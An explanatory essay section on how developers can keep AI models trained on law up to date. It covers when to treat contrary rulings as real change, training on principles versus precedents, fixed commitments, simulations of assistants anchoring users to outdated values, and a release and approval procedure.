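Waiting makes more sense when a lower court departs from a precedent without the power to overrule it. Suppose 2% of rules change in a year. Suppose also that 10% of decisions under an unchanged rule come out the other way, through mistakes or unusual facts, and that 90% of decisions under a changed rule follow the new one. After n contrary decisions in a row by independent judges, the chance that the rule has really changed is:

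P = 0.02 · 0.9ⁿ / (0.02 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.98 · 0.1ⁿ)

This gives 16% after one decision, 62% after two and 94% after three. With these invented figures, a developer should note the first contrary decision and wait for more before relabelling anything. The developer doesn't need to wait when a supreme court overrules a precedent, because that decision itself changes the rule.

### Telling a real change from noise

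Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's moral judgments change for no obvious reason. They asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. There were five sessions of 60 choices each, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

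When shown the same pair repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. They divided participants at the median by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and again by how closely a simple model of their choices in one session matched a model of their choices in the next. The table compares the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures with the 147 in the more stable half on both.

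| Prediction method | Extra errors for the least stable group |
|---|---|
| Small neural network trained on one person's choices | 16 percentage points |
| GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices | 5 percentage points |

GPT-2 had the smaller gap, but it made more errors than the individual models for every group, so it wasn't the better choice on that basis. Part of the difference between the groups is expected, because no model can predict random answers. Better evidence of real change is that errors grew as the training data aged. For the least stable group, this trend was statistically significant in three of the four tests. The study covered only days or weeks, so it provides little evidence about how values change over years.

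Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone why people changed. Some participants, for example, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should probably prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

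Courts already publish their reasons, and a court that overrules a precedent normally says so and explains why. These explanations are imperfect evidence of what changed, because a court can present a large change as a minor distinction.

### Training on principles

A developer could instead train a model on the principles behind the law and have it look up the current rules. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a judge should first find interpretations that fit existing decisions, then choose the one that shows the legal system in its best moral light. Dworkin compared law to courtesy. A man might once have shown courtesy by taking off his hat, and people might later show it in other ways, but the value behind the customs is the same.

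Caputo proposes giving models a ranking of principles, along with decided cases that show what each one requires. He thinks examples from different periods are especially useful because they show how a value can stay the same while its applications change. Overruled cases therefore remain useful. A model trained on both *Plessy* and *Brown*, with their dates, could learn which application of equality the Court rejected and why.

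Learning the principles behind a ruling helps a model most when the ruling doesn't apply them to every case they cover. A model trained on the reasoning in *Brown* might have concluded that segregated buses were wrong two years before the Court did. The majority in *Dobbs* said its decision cast no doubt on precedents that did not concern abortion, but the dissenters warned that its reasoning threatened other rights, including contraception. A model that extended that reasoning might have falsely told users that they had already lost those rights. When a model states the law, it has to follow the current rule rather than its own view of where the principle leads.

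Principles also leave many hard cases open. The majority in *Plessy* claimed to be applying equal protection. In *Dobbs*, the majority wanted elected legislatures to decide abortion policy, while the dissent relied on women's liberty and equality. Dworkin argued that judges should give less weight to majority opinion when basic rights are at stake, but this requires someone to decide which rights are basic.

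The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Caputo sets against Dworkin, worries that broad principles can justify almost anything. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), for example, Justice Holmes upheld forced sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein would start from particular cases, because people who disagree about principles can often agree on a result. But those cases can be overruled. Sunstein treated *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a right to abortion, as a fixed point for legal reasoning, and Caputo notes that it turned out not to be one.

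### Commitments that courts cannot change

Some laws are bad enough that a model shouldn't follow them even while they are in force. Kolt and colleagues give laws supporting genocide and slavery as examples. A model with a fixed commitment against racial segregation would have opposed it throughout the 58 years between *Plessy*, which upheld segregation, and *Brown*, which ruled against it in public schools.

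*Dobbs* shows the difficulty. In 1990, one developer could have fixed a commitment to abortion rights in its model, and another the opposite commitment, with equal confidence. Neither model would have responded to later elections or court decisions, and a large part of the public would have seen each as an imposition. Kolt and colleagues suggest human rights treaties as a backstop. These treaties clearly forbid racial discrimination, but governments disagree about what the treaties require on abortion. Kolt and colleagues also raise harder cases, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections.

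The list of fixed commitments should therefore be short, public and limited to matters of very broad agreement. It should govern what the model does, not how it describes the law. A model committed against segregation should still describe segregated railway carriages as lawful in 1930, but it should refuse to help design a new system of them.

A model can also disagree with a law without disobeying it. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and Kolt and colleagues worry about AI systems that never contest an established interpretation. An assistant can help a user argue that a precedent is wrong. If assistants refused, fewer people might bring the cases that could correct a court's mistakes.

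Each position is strongest for a different part of the model's behaviour. The model's statements of the law should change as soon as the law does. Its conduct should normally follow the law in force where the user is, subject to the fixed commitments. Its general values should come from principles and reasons drawn from many cases, each labelled with its date, so that no single ruling changes them much.

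### The cost of holding users back

A slow model can delay its users as well as itself. Tomašev and colleagues simulate people whose AI assistants pull them toward the values they used to hold, while the norms of their society drift slowly or change suddenly. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, a user's values V change at each step as follows:

V(next) = V + α · (M − V) + w · (E − V)

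As before, M is the assistant's picture of V, updated at the rate λ. E is the set of values that suits current conditions. The strength of the assistant's influence is α, which they call alignment strength, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. If E moves steadily by v at each step, these equations imply that the user eventually trails behind it by:

gap = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

With w at 0.1 and no influence from the assistant, the user lags 10 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, the lag is 20 steps. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, with λ at 0.01, the lag grows to 110 steps. An influential assistant therefore does far more harm when its information is old. This fits the main finding of Tomašev and colleagues, that keeping alignment strength fixed risks locking in outdated values and that an adaptive approach may work better.

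The simulations also produce "trust traps," in which a user and an assistant that are both out of date can keep relying on each other, because people use an assistant more when it agrees with them. A lawyer who learned *Chevron* in law school might see nothing wrong with a model that still applies it, so developers can't depend on user complaints to learn that the law has changed.

The simulations can't show which changes a model should adopt. They measure success by closeness to current norms, so they count slowness as a loss even when the new norm is worse than the old one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral necessity. The lags are also hypothetical, since nobody has measured α or λ for real users.

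### An update procedure

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for updating a model trained on law. The procedure below combines the positions above with the dated records each label needs.

1. **Watch for triggers.** Check official sources daily for rulings by the highest courts and for statutes about to take effect. Run the citator before every round of training. Send contrary decisions by lower courts, and doctrines that show signs of capture, to a lawyer for review.

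2. **Record the change.** Add the ruling to the lookup database with its date, court and scope, and mark it as provisional if a court could still recall or suspend it. Give it an identifier and attach that identifier to every label it affects.

3. **Withdraw the expired labels.** When a court overrules a case, stop using the labels that give its rule as today's law. Keep them as dated records of the old law, and leave labels on the case's other holdings alone.

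4. **Get approval.** The more a change affects the model's conduct or values, the more people should have to agree to it. Drawing reviewers at random, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for judges, makes it harder for one person's views to decide the matter.

| What would change | Who approves it | When |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says the law is | One lawyer, with a second checking | The same day |
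| What it helps with or refuses | Three reviewers drawn at random from a larger pool, including outsiders | Before the next release |
| A fixed commitment | Senior management, after publishing the proposal and its reasons for comment | No deadline |

5. **Retrain and test.** Start from a copy that never learned the withdrawn labels, if there is one. Then run the paired-date test and check that answers about unrelated rules haven't moved.

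6. **Keep a way back.** Suppose a March release includes 40 legal changes and a court recalls one of those rulings in May. Going back to the February model would undo the other 39. With the identifiers, the developer can restore only the labels that the recalled ruling changed and retrain from the February copy with the rest. Keeping provisional rulings in the lookup database, and out of training, avoids most of this work.

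### How long a model stays out of date

The release schedule determines how stale the weights become between updates. Let h be the share of answers that change each year, L the time between the end of data collection and release, and R the time between releases. A model's data are L years old on the day of its release and L + R years old when the next model replaces it, so on average:

stale share ≈ h · (L + R/2)

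The NitiBench figure for Thai civil law, 2.3% of citations in two years, suggests that h can be a little over 1% a year. If h is 1%, L is six months and R is a year, the average stale share is 1% × (0.5 + 0.5), or 1%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it overestimates the stale share if some rules change back.

Cutting three months from L reduces the stale share as much as cutting six months from R, so speeding up testing and approval may be cheaper than training new models more often. If the developer also waits five years before adopting each change, the delay grows by five years and the average stale share rises from 1% to 6%.

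A single sweeping overruling can have the same average but a very different effect. Suppose the only change in another area over 30 years is one ruling that reverses 30% of the answers in a day. The next model to include the ruling will arrive 6 to 18 months later, depending on when the ruling falls in the release cycle, or 12 months later on average.

| | Slow area | One sweeping overruling |
|---|---|---|
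| Answers that change | 1% every year | 30% on one day in 30 years |
| Average stale share over 30 years | 1% | 1% |
| Highest stale share | 1.5% | 30% |

In the slow area, an annual release is probably enough, with the lookup database covering changes in between. After the sweeping overruling, almost a third of the model's answers would be wrong for about a year, probably when the most people were asking about the new rule. An extra release two months after the ruling would reduce the average error rate over 30 years from 1% to about 0.2%. The developer can update the database on the day of the ruling, but that may not change how the model handles close cases.
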